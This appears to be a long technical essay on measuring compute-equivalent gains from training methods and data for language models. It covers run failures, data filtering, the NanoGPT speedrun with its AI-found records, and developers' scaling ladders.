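Zhou and colleagues also found almost no benefit from giving the embedding layer its own learning rate, which is hard to reconcile with Kalra and Barkeshli's result. Differences in architecture may explain the discrepancy. Zhou and colleagues' models used QK-Norm, which normalizes queries and keys, and their attention scores did not grow excessively with width under the standard rules. The growth reappeared when they calculated the scores without QK-Norm.

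The hypersphere paper gives a direct multiplier for a newer set of transfer rules. It combines a version of Muon that holds each weight matrix at a fixed overall size with rules for adjusting the learning rate to depth and training length. With the learning rate tuned only on the smallest model, the combination had a multiplier of 1.58x over ordinary Muon at 6 × 10^21 FLOP, and the advantage grew with scale. The optimizer's developers had claimed that its learning rate carries over to deeper models without adjustment, but the paper shows that the rate still has to fall as depth increases. Because the ordinary Muon baseline had transfer rules of its own, the 1.58x doesn't measure the value of having transfer rules at all.

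### The expected cost of failed runs

If a run has a probability p of failing, and the developer loses all its compute and starts again, the expected cost is

C + pC + p²C + ... = C/(1 − p)

A method that cuts the chance of failure from 10% to 2% therefore lowers the expected compute from 1.111C to 1.020C, a gain of 1.09x. This is about the same as Gundlach and colleagues' gain from replacing LayerNorm with RMSNorm, but an experiment that compares only finished runs would give 1.0x. If the method adds 10% to the compute for each step, it isn't worth using for this gain alone.

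The formula probably overstates the loss, because developers watch their runs and save copies of the model along the way. If a failure wastes a fraction q of a run, the expected compute is C × (1 + q × p/(1 − p)). With q = 0.2, the same improvement in reliability is worth only 1.02x. The gain is larger when the original method is much less reliable. Cutting failures from 50% to 10% is worth 1.8x if each failure wastes the whole run.

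In the GPT-3 proxy search, 18% of the shorter runs and 32% of the longer ones diverged. These rates are illustrative, because the search deliberately tried learning rates across a thousandfold range, and a developer would never choose most of those settings for a large run.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. That may be reasonable after a hardware fault, but not when the settings are bad. The full-size GPT-3 run with muP kept diverging until the researchers switched from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers. They suspected that muP had chosen more aggressive settings, so the method that reduced the compute needed for tuning may also have made the run harder to finish. The run would probably have failed again if repeated unchanged, and the expected compute grows without limit as p approaches 1.

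### Runs that the old method cannot finish

Suppose an old and a new method reach identical losses up to 10^22 FLOP, but every larger run with the old method diverges. The multiplier is 1 at every budget where both work. If the new method trains successfully with 10^23 FLOP, no amount of compute lets the old one match it, so the multiplier is undefined, as it is when an old method's loss levels off.

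A more useful number is how much compute each method can turn into a better model. For a developer with budget B, the gain in usable compute is

min(B, largest run with the new method) / min(B, largest run with the old method)

If the new method works up to 10^24 FLOP, a developer with 10^21 FLOP gains nothing, one with 10^23 gains 10x, and one with 10^24 gains 100x. These are not compute-equivalent gains, and a forecaster who multiplied them by growth in physical compute would count the larger budget twice.

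Patel and Han argued in September 2026 that model research has contributed mainly by removing limits on how much compute developers could use. As models, passages, training runs and computing clusters grow, gradients can explode or vanish, memory can run out and training can become too slow. Their experiment found a gain of only 3.7x from six years of better model recipes, but it stopped at 10^19 FLOP and so couldn't test this claim. One of their examples, mixture-of-experts, also has a large compute multiplier by the ordinary measure.

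Gundlach and colleagues similarly write that RMSNorm and newer learning-rate schedules, which brought only small FLOP gains in their results, materially improve stability and make models easier to train. The hypersphere paper offers some direct evidence. The loss advantage of two components, a gate on the attention output and a new way of weighting experts, shrank as compute increased, but both continued to suppress spikes in the network's internal signals. A multiplier measured at ever larger budgets would approach 1, suggesting that the components were becoming useless. Still, smoother signals don't prove that a run would have failed without them.

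### When another fix would have worked

When the old method diverges, the multiplier is undefined, but it becomes finite if a workaround such as a lower learning rate lets the run finish. Wen and colleagues found that a badly chosen learning rate could make AdamW take up to twice as long. If lowering the rate prevents divergence with no more than that slowdown, a stability method that permits the best rate is worth at most about 2x. A researcher should compare the method with whichever alternative finishes the run using the least compute, including the compute spent tuning that alternative.

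By this standard, muP is probably worth little to a developer who already has QK-Norm and a good formula for the learning rate, or who has corrected the embedding learning rate. Its historical value could be much higher. *Tensor Programs V* had already explained in 2022 that embeddings learn too slowly in wide models, and Kalra and Barkeshli found their simpler fix by examining the parts of muP. A substitute derived from the original finding shouldn't reduce the credit for discovering it, though it does reduce what developers would lose today without the original.

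Ablations can badly undervalue methods that can substitute for one another. Suppose that either of two fixes raises the largest possible run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP. Removing one from a recipe that has both changes nothing, so each appears to be worth 1x, but removing both shrinks the largest possible run 100-fold. A Shapley value would give each fix 10x. The retro transformer showed the opposite pattern, because the gains measured by removing components one at a time multiplied to more than the total gain.

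### FlashAttention and the unit of cost

FlashAttention has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.0x by definition, because it saves time but not FLOP. It computes the same result as ordinary attention, but in small blocks, to avoid repeatedly moving a large table of scores in and out of slow memory. Sanderson and colleagues' figures for their smaller model imply a gain of about 1.06x in training steps, but this is most likely noise, since the calculation is the same.

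The gain in processor-hours depends on how much of the training time attention takes up. If attention takes 20% of the time and FlashAttention makes it three times as fast, the whole run becomes 1.15 times as fast. With longer passages, attention might take 60% of the time, and the run would become 1.67 times as fast. At some length, ordinary attention's table no longer fits in memory, and the multiplier is undefined even in hours. The switch to 32-bit numbers in the GPT-3 run had the opposite effect, because it left the FLOP count unchanged but doubled the memory per number.

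## Better data against better model recipes, 2019 to 2025

Training text has improved over the same years as architectures and optimizers, so comparing an old model with a new one mixes two kinds of progress. In September 2026, Patel and Han tried to separate them by training old and new model recipes on old and new datasets. At the largest budget they tested, six years of improvements gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0x for data and 3.7x for recipes. It isn't clear how well this result holds for larger models, and combining the two gains is not straightforward.

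### Seven recipes and seven datasets

For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the research institute Ai2, and include most of the small changes to normalization, position encoding and activation functions made between those two models. The datasets begin with OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. They end with UltraFineWeb, which draws on much larger scrapes of the web and filters them with more sophisticated methods, such as a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

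The training budgets ranged from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer, passages of 2,048 tokens and batches of about 262,000 tokens. For each pairing of recipe and dataset, Patel and Han tried different model sizes at each budget and chose the one with the lowest loss on held-out text from the same dataset. They tuned the learning rate at five combinations of model size and data, then fitted a formula to set it for other combinations. For OLMo-2, they used the learning rates Ai2 had published for small models.

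They compared recipes and datasets by their average score on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. They couldn't compare losses across datasets, because some text is easier to predict, and any single test text would favor the training data most like it. To calculate a multiplier, they divided the reference's compute budget by the smallest budget at which the newer recipe or dataset matched the reference's score.

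The 3.7x leaves out the largest gains from better models, because GPT-2 was already a transformer and OLMo-2 does not use mixture-of-experts. Each recipe also used its best model size, so the 3.7x includes no gain from the Chinchilla rule, though that gain would have been small at these budgets.

### What the two gains add up to

Measured by logarithms, better data supplied about 65% of the combined gain from data and models, a little less than twice as much as models. The natural logarithm of data's 12.0-fold gain is 2.48, and that of the models' 3.7-fold gain is 1.31. Patel and Han instead divide 12.0 by 3.7 and say that data brought 3.24 times as much efficiency as models. This ratio is misleading as a way to divide credit. If models had not improved at all, their multiplier would be 1, and the ratio would give data only 12 times as much credit as models, when data should get all of it.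 Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

| Change | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 1.51x (1.45x to 1.57x) | 12x |
| Model recipe only | 1.24x (1.19x to 1.29x) | 3.7x |
| Product of the two | 1.87x | 44x |
| Both changed together, measured | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) | 15x |

The last row shows that replacing both the recipe and the data reduced the compute needed by 15x, which is surprising because multiplying the separate gains would predict about three times as much. The ranges in the table cover one standard deviation. Compounding the upper end for the joint gain gives 20x, still below the 26x from multiplying the lower ends of the separate gains, so noise is probably not the whole explanation.

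The shortfall means that the size of each gain depended on whether the other component was old or new. If the 12x is what new data did for the old recipe, then switching to the new recipe added only 1.25x. If the 3.7x is what the new recipe did with old data, then switching to the new data added about 4.1x. (If Patel and Han instead measured each gain with the other component new, then 1.25x and 4.1x are the gains with the other component old.) Averaging the logarithms of the gains over both orders, as a Shapley value does, gives 7.0x for data and 2.15x for models. Data then accounts for 72% of the combined gain on a log scale, so it contributes more even without the assumption that the gains multiply.

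### Additive scores and multiplied compute

Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two kinds of gains as mostly independent. They trained all 49 pairings of recipe and dataset at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP and fitted a simple model:

score = average + recipe effect + data effect

This explained 88% of the variation in OLMES scores. The remaining 12% includes both interactions and noise, which they couldn't separate because they trained each pairing with only one random seed.

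The 88% is compatible with a joint gain of only 15x, because it describes how scores add at one compute budget, not how compute savings multiply. Suppose that new data raises the score by 4 points, a new recipe raises it by 2, and both together raise it by 6. If every combination of data and recipe loses 4 points when its compute falls tenfold, the gains are 10x from the data, 3.2x from the recipe and 32x from both, which is the product of the first two. But if the new data and recipe together lose 5 points per tenfold cut, the 6 points correspond to a gain of only about 16x, half of what multiplying the separate gains predicts, even though the scores still add.

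A steeper curve would make the modern combination better at large budgets, even though it would make the saving at 10^19 FLOP look smaller. Patel and Han don't report whether this happened. A fit to 49 scores can also be good on average but inaccurate at the corner of the grid that combines the newest recipe with the newest data.

The joint rate of 1.57x a year is also well below the roughly 3x that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Patel and Han suggest their experiment was too small to show improvements that grow with scale or help mainly with long passages. They also held the tokenizer fixed and tested only one recipe and one dataset for each year.

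### Whether the benchmark favored certain data

The Pile, a dataset from EleutherAI, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The Pile combines 22 sources, including medical papers, computer code, patents, legal opinions and parliamentary proceedings. Patel and Han think that little of this material helps a model answer multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A test of programming or legal knowledge might well have put the Pile ahead. The data multiplier therefore measures how much web datasets improved at preparing models for this kind of question, rather than their overall improvement.

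This problem is hard to avoid because modern filters often select text for its effect on benchmarks. A classifier that learns to find such text can improve a model's general abilities, its performance on similar tests, or both, and OLMES can't separate these effects. Patel and Han acknowledge that the best data for coding or problem-solving benchmarks would probably be quite different.

Loss and benchmark scores can also rank recipes differently. GPT-NeoX's recipe had a worse benchmark score than GPT-2's at 10^19 FLOP, although it had done better at smaller budgets and had a lower loss on educational web text. Patel and Han suspect noise in the benchmarks. They chose model sizes by loss and then compared benchmark scores, so some of their models may not have been the best size for OLMES. When Wang and colleagues varied only the training settings, all their final losses were within 1% of the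 lowest, but the run with the lowest loss did not have the highest benchmark score.

They also warn that the error bars on the model gains are too narrow, because they tuned little besides the learning rate. As with optimizers, poor settings for either recipe could raise or lower the 3.7x figure by a fair amount.

### Why filtering may matter less to large models

Patel and Han themselves raise another objection, that filtering may help large models less. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits when filtering removes useless text, but a large one may have room for nearly everything, including a lot of bad text.

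Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested this with random samples of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most open training sets. They began with a sample of about 670 million tokens and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter required a few common English words and kept 50% of the text. The strictest, the full procedure used to build the DCLM-Baseline dataset, kept 2.1%. They trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time, repeating the text as often as needed, and measured the average loss on three other text collections.

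Models with 15 million parameters trained on the unfiltered sample seemed unlikely ever to catch up with those trained on four of the five filtered samples. With 330 million parameters or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample beat those trained on any of the five after enough training. The unfiltered sample went from the worst choice at low compute to the best at high compute. A filter's compute-equivalent gain therefore starts above 1, shrinks as the budget grows and eventually falls below 1. Past that point the gain may be undefined, because models trained on the unfiltered sample reach losses that those trained on filtered samples never do.

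Larger models could learn even from deliberately damaged text. Mohri and colleagues took additional web pages, shuffled the words on each page and added the results to the sample. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than with the original sample alone. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains "France" and "Paris" close together, which may be enough for a model to learn the connection.

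### Compute relative to the supply of text

These results don't mean that today's developers should stop filtering. The more text there is, the more training it takes for unfiltered text to overtake filtered text. For a model with a billion parameters, it took about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through 2 billion tokens and ten through 10 billion. Extrapolating to a 240-trillion-token collection from Common Crawl, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would overtake RefinedWeb, a moderately filtered dataset, at around 10^30 FLOP. That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10^26 FLOP they give for the largest current training runs. The ten passes through 10 billion tokens took roughly 6 × 10^20 FLOP, so the estimate extrapolates more than nine orders of magnitude beyond that run.

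The value of filtering therefore depends on compute relative to the supply of text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues had already argued in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) that the best filter depends on the compute budget, because the best text becomes less useful each time a model trains on it. Forethought cites the 2026 result as a sign that some gains may shrink as compute increases, whereas the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows.

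By this standard, Patel and Han's experiment strongly favored filtering. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which is less than even OpenWebText contains. The experiment therefore didn't capture the benefit of the newer datasets' much larger size. Above roughly 4 × 10^20 FLOP, a compute-optimal run would need more than four passes through OpenWebText, and earlier research found diminishing returns beyond about four. At larger budgets, the gain from better filtering should shrink while the gain from having more text grows, so the 12x could be either too high or too low for a large model.

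In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that up to ten passes through DCLM-Baseline, a filtered dataset, gave better results than a single pass through RefinedWeb, which is ten times larger. This required adjusting the weight decay. The result doesn't contradict Mohri and colleagues, who trained on both datasets for as long as the results kept improving.

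DCLM-Baseline has about 3.8 trillion tokens. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with 20 tokens per parameter would need about 41 trillion, or 11 passes over the dataset. The largest developers may therefore be close to the limit of what Fang and colleagues tested, and many train well beyond 20 tokens per parameter. They might do better with a somewhat looser filter, though it would still be much stricter than no filter.

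Mohri and colleagues studied dense models without synthetic text or post-training and judged them mainly by loss. They cite research that found quality filters can raise benchmark scores without lowering the loss on high-quality text. If so, filtering could still raise scores on benchmarks like OLMES at budgets where it no longer lowers the loss.

### Estimates from 3x to 12x

Published data gains depend heavily on which datasets researchers compare. DataComp-LM, the project that produced DCLM-Baseline, claimed a gain of about 10x, but most older web datasets differ from one another by only about 3x. The 10x figure calls for some caution because it comes from people promoting their own dataset, though it is close to Patel and Han's 12x. Both figures measure the gain from moving to heavily filtered modern data, so neither is a good guide to what a developer would gain by moving from one recent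 dataset to another.

Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates from other studies that put the gain from better data selection at 3x at most. They consider these estimates highly uncertain and leave them out of their reconstruction of progress. Their own experiments measure loss on a fixed kind of text, where better data is likely to help less. For example, a dataset full of mathematics and careful explanations might greatly improve a model's answers while barely improving its predictions of ordinary web pages.

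### Millidge's argument for data

Before Patel and Han's experiment, Beren Millidge had argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data, and that they should treat compute, algorithms and data as three separate inputs. Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a Chinese model that performs far better than Meta's older Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup. Qwen3 trained on more text, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and questions chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks measure. Llama 2 would probably do better on questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but benchmarks don't include such questions.

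Millidge also cites the revenue of two data-labeling companies, Scale AI and Surge AI. Each took in around $1 billion, mostly from large AI developers, as far as Millidge could tell. This is good evidence that developers value the data, but it doesn't give a compute multiplier. Some of the money pays for new abilities that no realistic amount of compute would have produced with the old text.

Millidge proposed settling the question by training model recipes from 2022 and 2025 on data from each year with equal compute, and was confident that the data would matter more. Patel and Han's grid is close to this test and supports his prediction, but it uses public web datasets rather than the specialized and synthetic data Millidge mainly had in mind. Their 12x figure therefore can't confirm his whole argument. Private data might be worth much more than 12x on the tasks it targets, and perhaps nothing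 on others.

One reader replied with a calculation from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, which attributed 6,930x of the field's estimated 22,000x to specific algorithms. That seemed to leave at most about 3x for data. A coauthor answered that the remainder isn't an estimate of data's contribution and that, as the reader had also noted, the paper's multipliers measure loss, not performance on tasks. Most of Millidge's examples concern benchmarks, so his view conflicts with the paper less than it seems.

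In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho finds the argument plausible but incomplete. His best guess is that efficiency improves 10x a year, which would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. That seems far too much for the visible changes in architecture to explain. Better data, especially synthetic text and distillation, could explain a large part of the gain. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data also found very fast progress, so Ho doubts that data alone explains the numbers.

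### Byrnes's breakdown and the replies

Steven Byrnes reached a similar conclusion from a single comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Nanochat, a small open model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it cost about $73, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier, a 600-fold reduction. Byrnes suggests this division:

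| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Lower hardware prices | 6x |
| Better learning algorithms | 5x |
| Software optimized for the hardware | 2.5x |
| Better data | 8x |

The factors multiply to 600x, but Byrnes chose them to show that the total was plausible, without measuring each one. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for 56% of the combined gain from data and learning algorithms, fairly close to Patel and Han's 65%. Byrnes's gains from data and algorithms multiply to 40x, but Patel and Han measured only 15x when they changed both. If 15x also holds for nanochat, cheaper hardware and better software would have to account for 40x instead of 15x.

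A commenter objected that Byrnes gave algorithms too little credit. Gopher, a 2021 model family, needed about a tenth as much compute as two 2023 families, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, to reach the same score on a common-sense test. None of the three used distillation or data aimed at the test, and Gopher's paper described no obvious algorithm that could explain the difference. The commenter took this as evidence for many unrecognized improvements in method.

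Byrnes replied that the training text could explain the 10x difference just as well. Gopher's dataset contained about 2.1 terabytes of books, around 20 times as much as the Pile, which the other two used, and far more news. Byrnes didn't claim that this proved data was the cause, since DeepMind could also have had better settings or unpublished methods. Without a version of Gopher trained on the Pile, nobody can say how much of the 10x came from the data.

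Other readers questioned the categories. One argued that synthetic data should count as algorithmic progress because better algorithms produce it, and another noted that the filters behind modern datasets are algorithms too. The label hardly matters to a developer deciding what to spend money on, but it matters more for forecasts, because a method can be reused on any text, while a filter can only select from text that already exists. Patel and Han point out that most of their datasets were selected from the same source, Common Crawl. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) adds that past improvements mostly brought data closer to the quality of the best human work, and that further gains will probably become harder once training data has passed that level.

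### Crediting a finding when the data also changed

Changing the dataset can matter more than changing the architecture. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of an architectural addition called Canon layers, cites Nvidia runs that trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens from different datasets. The models' average scores on ten tasks ranged from 53.2 to 60.1. This spread was larger than the gain from Canon layers on the same tasks, so changing the dataset along with the architecture could have hidden the gain or more than doubled it. The study trained all 64 of its own models on one dataset.

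Published models have no such control, but Patel and Han's rates give a rough correction for better data. Suppose a 2025 model with a new architecture needs a third of the compute to match a 2023 model. Two years of better data at 1.51x a year would account for about 2.3x, which leaves about 1.3x for the architecture and everything else that changed. The correction is rough because the rate comes from small models and one kind of benchmark, but ignoring it would credit the architecture with the full 3x.

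The same reasoning applies to the transformer of Chen and colleagues, with its 20x compute saving over GPT-3. If ordinary progress in data and recipes brought a 15x saving in the meantime, their new method contributed only about 1.3x. That is fairly close, perhaps by luck, to the 1.8x from their controlled comparison.

A method's value depends on the dataset, just as a component's value depends on the rest of the recipe. In Patel and Han's experiment, the same six years of recipe improvements were worth 3.7x in one setting and apparently about 1.25x in another. A test of what a finding is worth to current developers should therefore use current data.

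## The NanoGPT speedrun and developers' scaling ladders

Measuring each finding's effect before adding the next makes it easier to credit findings correctly. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train one small language model as fast as possible, records a time for every accepted change. AI developers do something similar in private with scaling ladders, which are series of increasingly large models on which they test a change before using it in an expensive run.

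### From 45 minutes to 77 seconds

Keller Jordan started the speedrun in 2024 from code by Andrej Karpathy that reproduced the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters) in 45 minutes. Contestants must use eight Nvidia H100 processors to reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out text from FineWeb, a public collection of web pages. According to the contest's project page, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT* (2024), they may change almost anything except the stream of training and test tokens. They must also submit enough runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that the average loss meets the target.

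| Record | Change | Time before | Time after | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Tuned learning rate, rotary encoding | 45 min | 31.4 min | 1.43x |
| 3 | Muon optimizer | 31.4 min | 24.9 min | 1.26x |
| 5 | New activation function, QK-Norm and two smaller changes | 22.3 min | 15.2 min | 1.47x |
| 7 | Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 13.1 min | 12.0 min | 1.09x |
| 12 | Faster attention code with much longer passages | 7.2 min | 5.03 min | 1.43x |
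| 18 | Tighter cap on the model's output scores | 3.57 min | 3.4 min | 1.05x |
| 69 | Memory access (found by the AI system Aster) | 96.8 s | 95.2 s | 1.02x |
| June 2026 | Changes found by Recursive's AI system | 79.7 s | 77.34 s | 1.03x |

METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes, 31 times faster than at the start. The average gain was under 5% per record. Yiping Wang (2026) reported the June record, which brought the total speedup to about 35x.

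Annualizing the 31x would give almost 7x a year, which is misleading because the contest began with an old recipe. METR found that the first 20 records mostly applied already published techniques and included only one original invention, Muon. Over the whole contest, imported ideas contributed 6.7x, adapted ideas 3.0x and new inventions 1.6x. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, by one of the researchers behind Gundlach and colleagues' paper, instead counts from GPT-2's release in 2019 and gets about 1.6x a year.

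### Records found by AI systems

AI systems began to set records in 2025. *Aster* (Bicker, 2026) lists gains of 1.3% for a system called Hiverge, 0.9% for Locus and 1.6% for Aster, about 4% in total. Aster took eight attempts to find its improvement, which reorganized how small programs on the processors load data and stopped them from repeating some calculations. A fourth system, Station, found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of the settings, a bug that human contestants had missed for months.

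METR rated all four contributions as shallow or moderate, but found them similar to other recent records. Each also credits a human, and the records don't include the number of failed attempts or the compute used in the search. Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a more automated process, in which the system proposes an idea, implements it, runs and validates the experiment, and uses the result to choose the next one. The system's 3% gain is larger than any of the three that Bicker lists.

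On a separate track of the contest, entrants may change only the optimizer, the initial weights and related settings, and the score is the number of training steps. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two AI agents made about 10,000 runs and reduced the record from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The agents were good at combining and tuning published methods, but they couldn't improve the baseline when the researchers required every idea to be new.

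Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports a later test of 18 models without internet access. Starting from a baseline of 3,290 steps, the best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726, against a human record of 2,600. This is a 1.21x saving in steps, though the methods were again similar to existing ones. It may not save time, because this track has no time limit and some optimizers take much longer per step. For example, the record of 2,930 used SOAP for some of the matrices.

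### What a record time measures

The recorded speedups are reliable as timings. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, reran the early records on their own processors and got nearly identical times. Each speedup's worth as a finding is harder to judge, because it depends on what the recipe already contained. In Prime Intellect's later test, the model Kimi K3 deleted two components that had produced its previous record, because a new form of normalization had made them useless. The official list would still show the gains they brought when they were new. Many records also combine several changes. The 1.47x speedup for record 5 came from four changes, and the list doesn't show how much each contributed.

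Training time can also fall because the code runs faster, not only because the model learns better. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* used AI models to estimate the FLOP behind each record and attributed only about 1.1x of the total speedup to anything other than using fewer FLOP. This looks too low for the early records, where a newer version of PyTorch gave a 1.09x speedup, dividing Muon's extra work among the processors gave 1.16x, and storing intermediate results less precisely gave 1.05x, which multiply to 1.33x. For one later period, *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough estimates that add up to 19 seconds saved by machine-learning changes and 9 by engineering.

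The token counts support the lower figure, however. By early 2025, contestants had cut the training data from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion, a factor of 13.7, while training time had fallen by a factor of 15. Time per token had therefore fallen by a factor of only about 1.1. New components such as Muon probably added work to each step, while engineering removed about as much. If so, faster code alone sped up training by more than 1.1x.

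Very small gains also depend on the timing rules. In early 2025 the organizers changed how they handled warm-up and banned a compiler setting, and the measured time for the same code rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes. That 2% difference is larger than any of the three AI-found gains that Bicker lists. The required significance test wouldn't detect a timing difference like this, because it checks whether the model reached the target loss, not whether the new code was faster.

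Failed ideas don't appear in the list. If contestants try a hundred small changes and submit the three that seem to help, some of the apparent gain may be luck. Prime Intellect guarded against this in its later test by requiring an average loss of 3.27859 over eight runs with fixed random seeds, a result that luck alone should produce about once in a thousand attempts.

### Whether the gains carry over to larger models

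Jordan agrees that some of the speedrun's methods probably won't work at scale, particularly those that impose extra structure on the network, such as capping its output scores. To test the others, he used the October 2024 recipe to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The training cost $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's reproduction. That is a 2.5x saving, compared with 3.4x to 3.8x for the small model at that date. On a logarithmic scale, roughly 70% of the gain carried over to a model twelve times larger, though one test score is weaker evidence than a full loss curve.

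Other evidence at this scale is similar. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* compares the main contest with one for a 350-million-parameter model and finds nearly equal gains, slightly larger for the main contest's smaller model. It suggests that some changes may be tricks that work only at one size. Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), says many of the recent improvements to nanochat came from the speedrun.

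Muon is the clearest case of a speedrun finding that developers adopted for much larger models, including GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. The automated searches of 2026 have not yet produced a comparable success, and Prime Intellect says it is not strongly convinced that methods from such a contest will scale.

Even experts find it hard to predict which methods will scale. Beam, a mixture-of-experts model from Reflection with 501 billion parameters, caps its output scores at 30, the value the speedrun used before record 18, although Jordan singled out this method as unlikely to scale. Beam's optimizer is AdamC, a version of Adam, rather than Muon, the speedrun's most successful invention.

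### How a scaling ladder works

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection decided what to include. Its ladder consists of models from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, below the final model's 23.4 billion. Within any experiment, every size, or tier, gets the same number of training tokens per active parameter and keeps the same ratio of width to depth. Reflection first trains the current recipe at each tier and fits a curve to the losses:

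L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute, b is negative, and c is the irreducible loss. Reflection then trains the changed recipe at each tier. If it reaches a loss L with compute C, its compute efficiency is

((L − c)/a)^(1/b) / C

The numerator is the compute the old recipe would need to reach the same loss, so compute efficiency is another name for the compute-equivalent gain.

The ladder greatly shortens the extrapolation. Tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so compute grows with the square of model size, and going from 6 billion to 23.4 billion active parameters multiplies compute by about 15. Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate by almost five orders of magnitude. Beam's final loss matched the prediction, but this confirms only the curve for the complete recipe. Nobody trained a full-size Beam with each change removed in turn, so the gains from individual changes at that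 size remain estimates.

### One tier in numbers

Chu, Pai and Ma (2026) publish enough figures in *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* to work through the calculation. Their architecture, NESTOR, extends mixture-of-experts to attention, so each token uses only some of the model's experts and attention parameters. They compared it with an ordinary mixture-of-experts model at four sizes.

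| Active parameters | Baseline loss | NESTOR loss | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 3.386 | 3.356 | 1.17x |
| 200 million | 3.108 | 3.092 | 1.13x |
| 500 million | 2.793 | 2.758 | 1.29x |
| 1 billion | 2.592 | 2.571 | 1.22x |

With C in units of 10^20 FLOP, a curve that fits the four baseline losses well is

L(C) = 1.335 × C^(−0.102) + 1.40

At 500 million active parameters, NESTOR reached a loss of 2.758 with about 0.66 units of compute. Subtracting 1.40 from the loss leaves 1.358, and dividing by 1.335 gives 1.017. Raising this to the power of −1/0.102 gives 0.846, the compute the baseline would need to reach the same loss. The gain is 0.846/0.66, or 1.28x, almost exactly the published figure.

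Four points don't determine the curve very precisely. With c fixed at 1.8, the curve fits them a little less well and the gain falls to about 1.23x. The result also depends on the baseline. When Chu and colleagues replaced the ordinary model's full attention with a kind that uses less compute because it covers only a limited distance back, the modified model came close to NESTOR at some sizes but fell further behind as the models grew.

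The four published gains go up and down without a clear trend. A straight line fitted to their logarithms rises by about 4% for each tenfold increase in compute, with a standard error of about 3%. Chu and colleagues also found nearly identical exponents for the two architectures, so it is reasonable to treat the gain as constant at about 1.2x. But the largest run used about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, and Beam used roughly 10,000 times as much. If the gain did rise by 4% per tenfold increase, it would be another 17% larger at Beam's scale.

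### The 5% threshold

Reflection treats a change in compute efficiency under 5% as indistinguishable from noise, which comes from the random starting weights and the limited sample of test text. On the curve above, 5% of compute at 500 million active parameters corresponds to a loss difference of 0.007. Chu and colleagues saw losses differ by about 0.010 between random seeds at 200 million, equivalent to about 6% of compute. Their 1.13x gain at that size becomes 1.16x with NESTOR's second seed.

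Testing at several tiers helps because a 6% gain at every tier is much less likely to be luck than a 6% gain at a single tier. Reflection accepts a change only if it helps reliably across tiers without harming stability or performance on other tests. It found little useful information in models below 500 million active parameters. The speedrun's model is about a quarter of that size.

A strict threshold can also exclude small, real gains that compound. None of the AI-found speedrun records in the table would pass it, yet twenty real gains of 3% would multiply to 1.8x if they were independent. The speedrun can accept such gains because each run takes a minute or two, so contestants can repeat it many times. Testing a model with 6 billion active parameters takes too much compute for a developer to repeat runs that often.

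An average over tiers can also hide a trend. Reflection reports that its classifier for web text had an average compute efficiency of 1.35x over the one used for DCLM-Baseline. That average could come from a steady gain of 1.35x or from a gain that fell from 1.5x at the smallest tier to 1.2x at the largest, and the falling gain would be worth much less in the final run.

Reflection did find a trend with model size when it tested how much web text to keep. It divided the text into twenty equal groups by quality. The smallest models did best with the top three groups, and the largest with the top six. Because the final run would be much longer than any test, Reflection kept nine. The trend agrees with Mohri and colleagues' results on filtering. A test at one size would have led to the wrong choice. Within those nine groups, repeating the better text more often was worth about another 10%.

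### Testing changes together and limiting the data

Reflection periodically combined many proposed changes and trained the next-largest tier with all of them, which reveals whether the changes interfere with one another. If the result passed, the combined recipe became the new baseline, so later proposals had to improve on everything already accepted. The gains in such a ledger are therefore measured against different reference methods, as speedrun records are.

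NESTOR shows why it can be important to test changes in combination. At 200 million active parameters, neither its new attention with ordinary experts nor its new arrangement of experts with ordinary attention beat the baseline by more than the variation between seeds. Combining the two brought a clear gain. A developer who tested each part separately and required a 5% gain from each would probably have rejected both.

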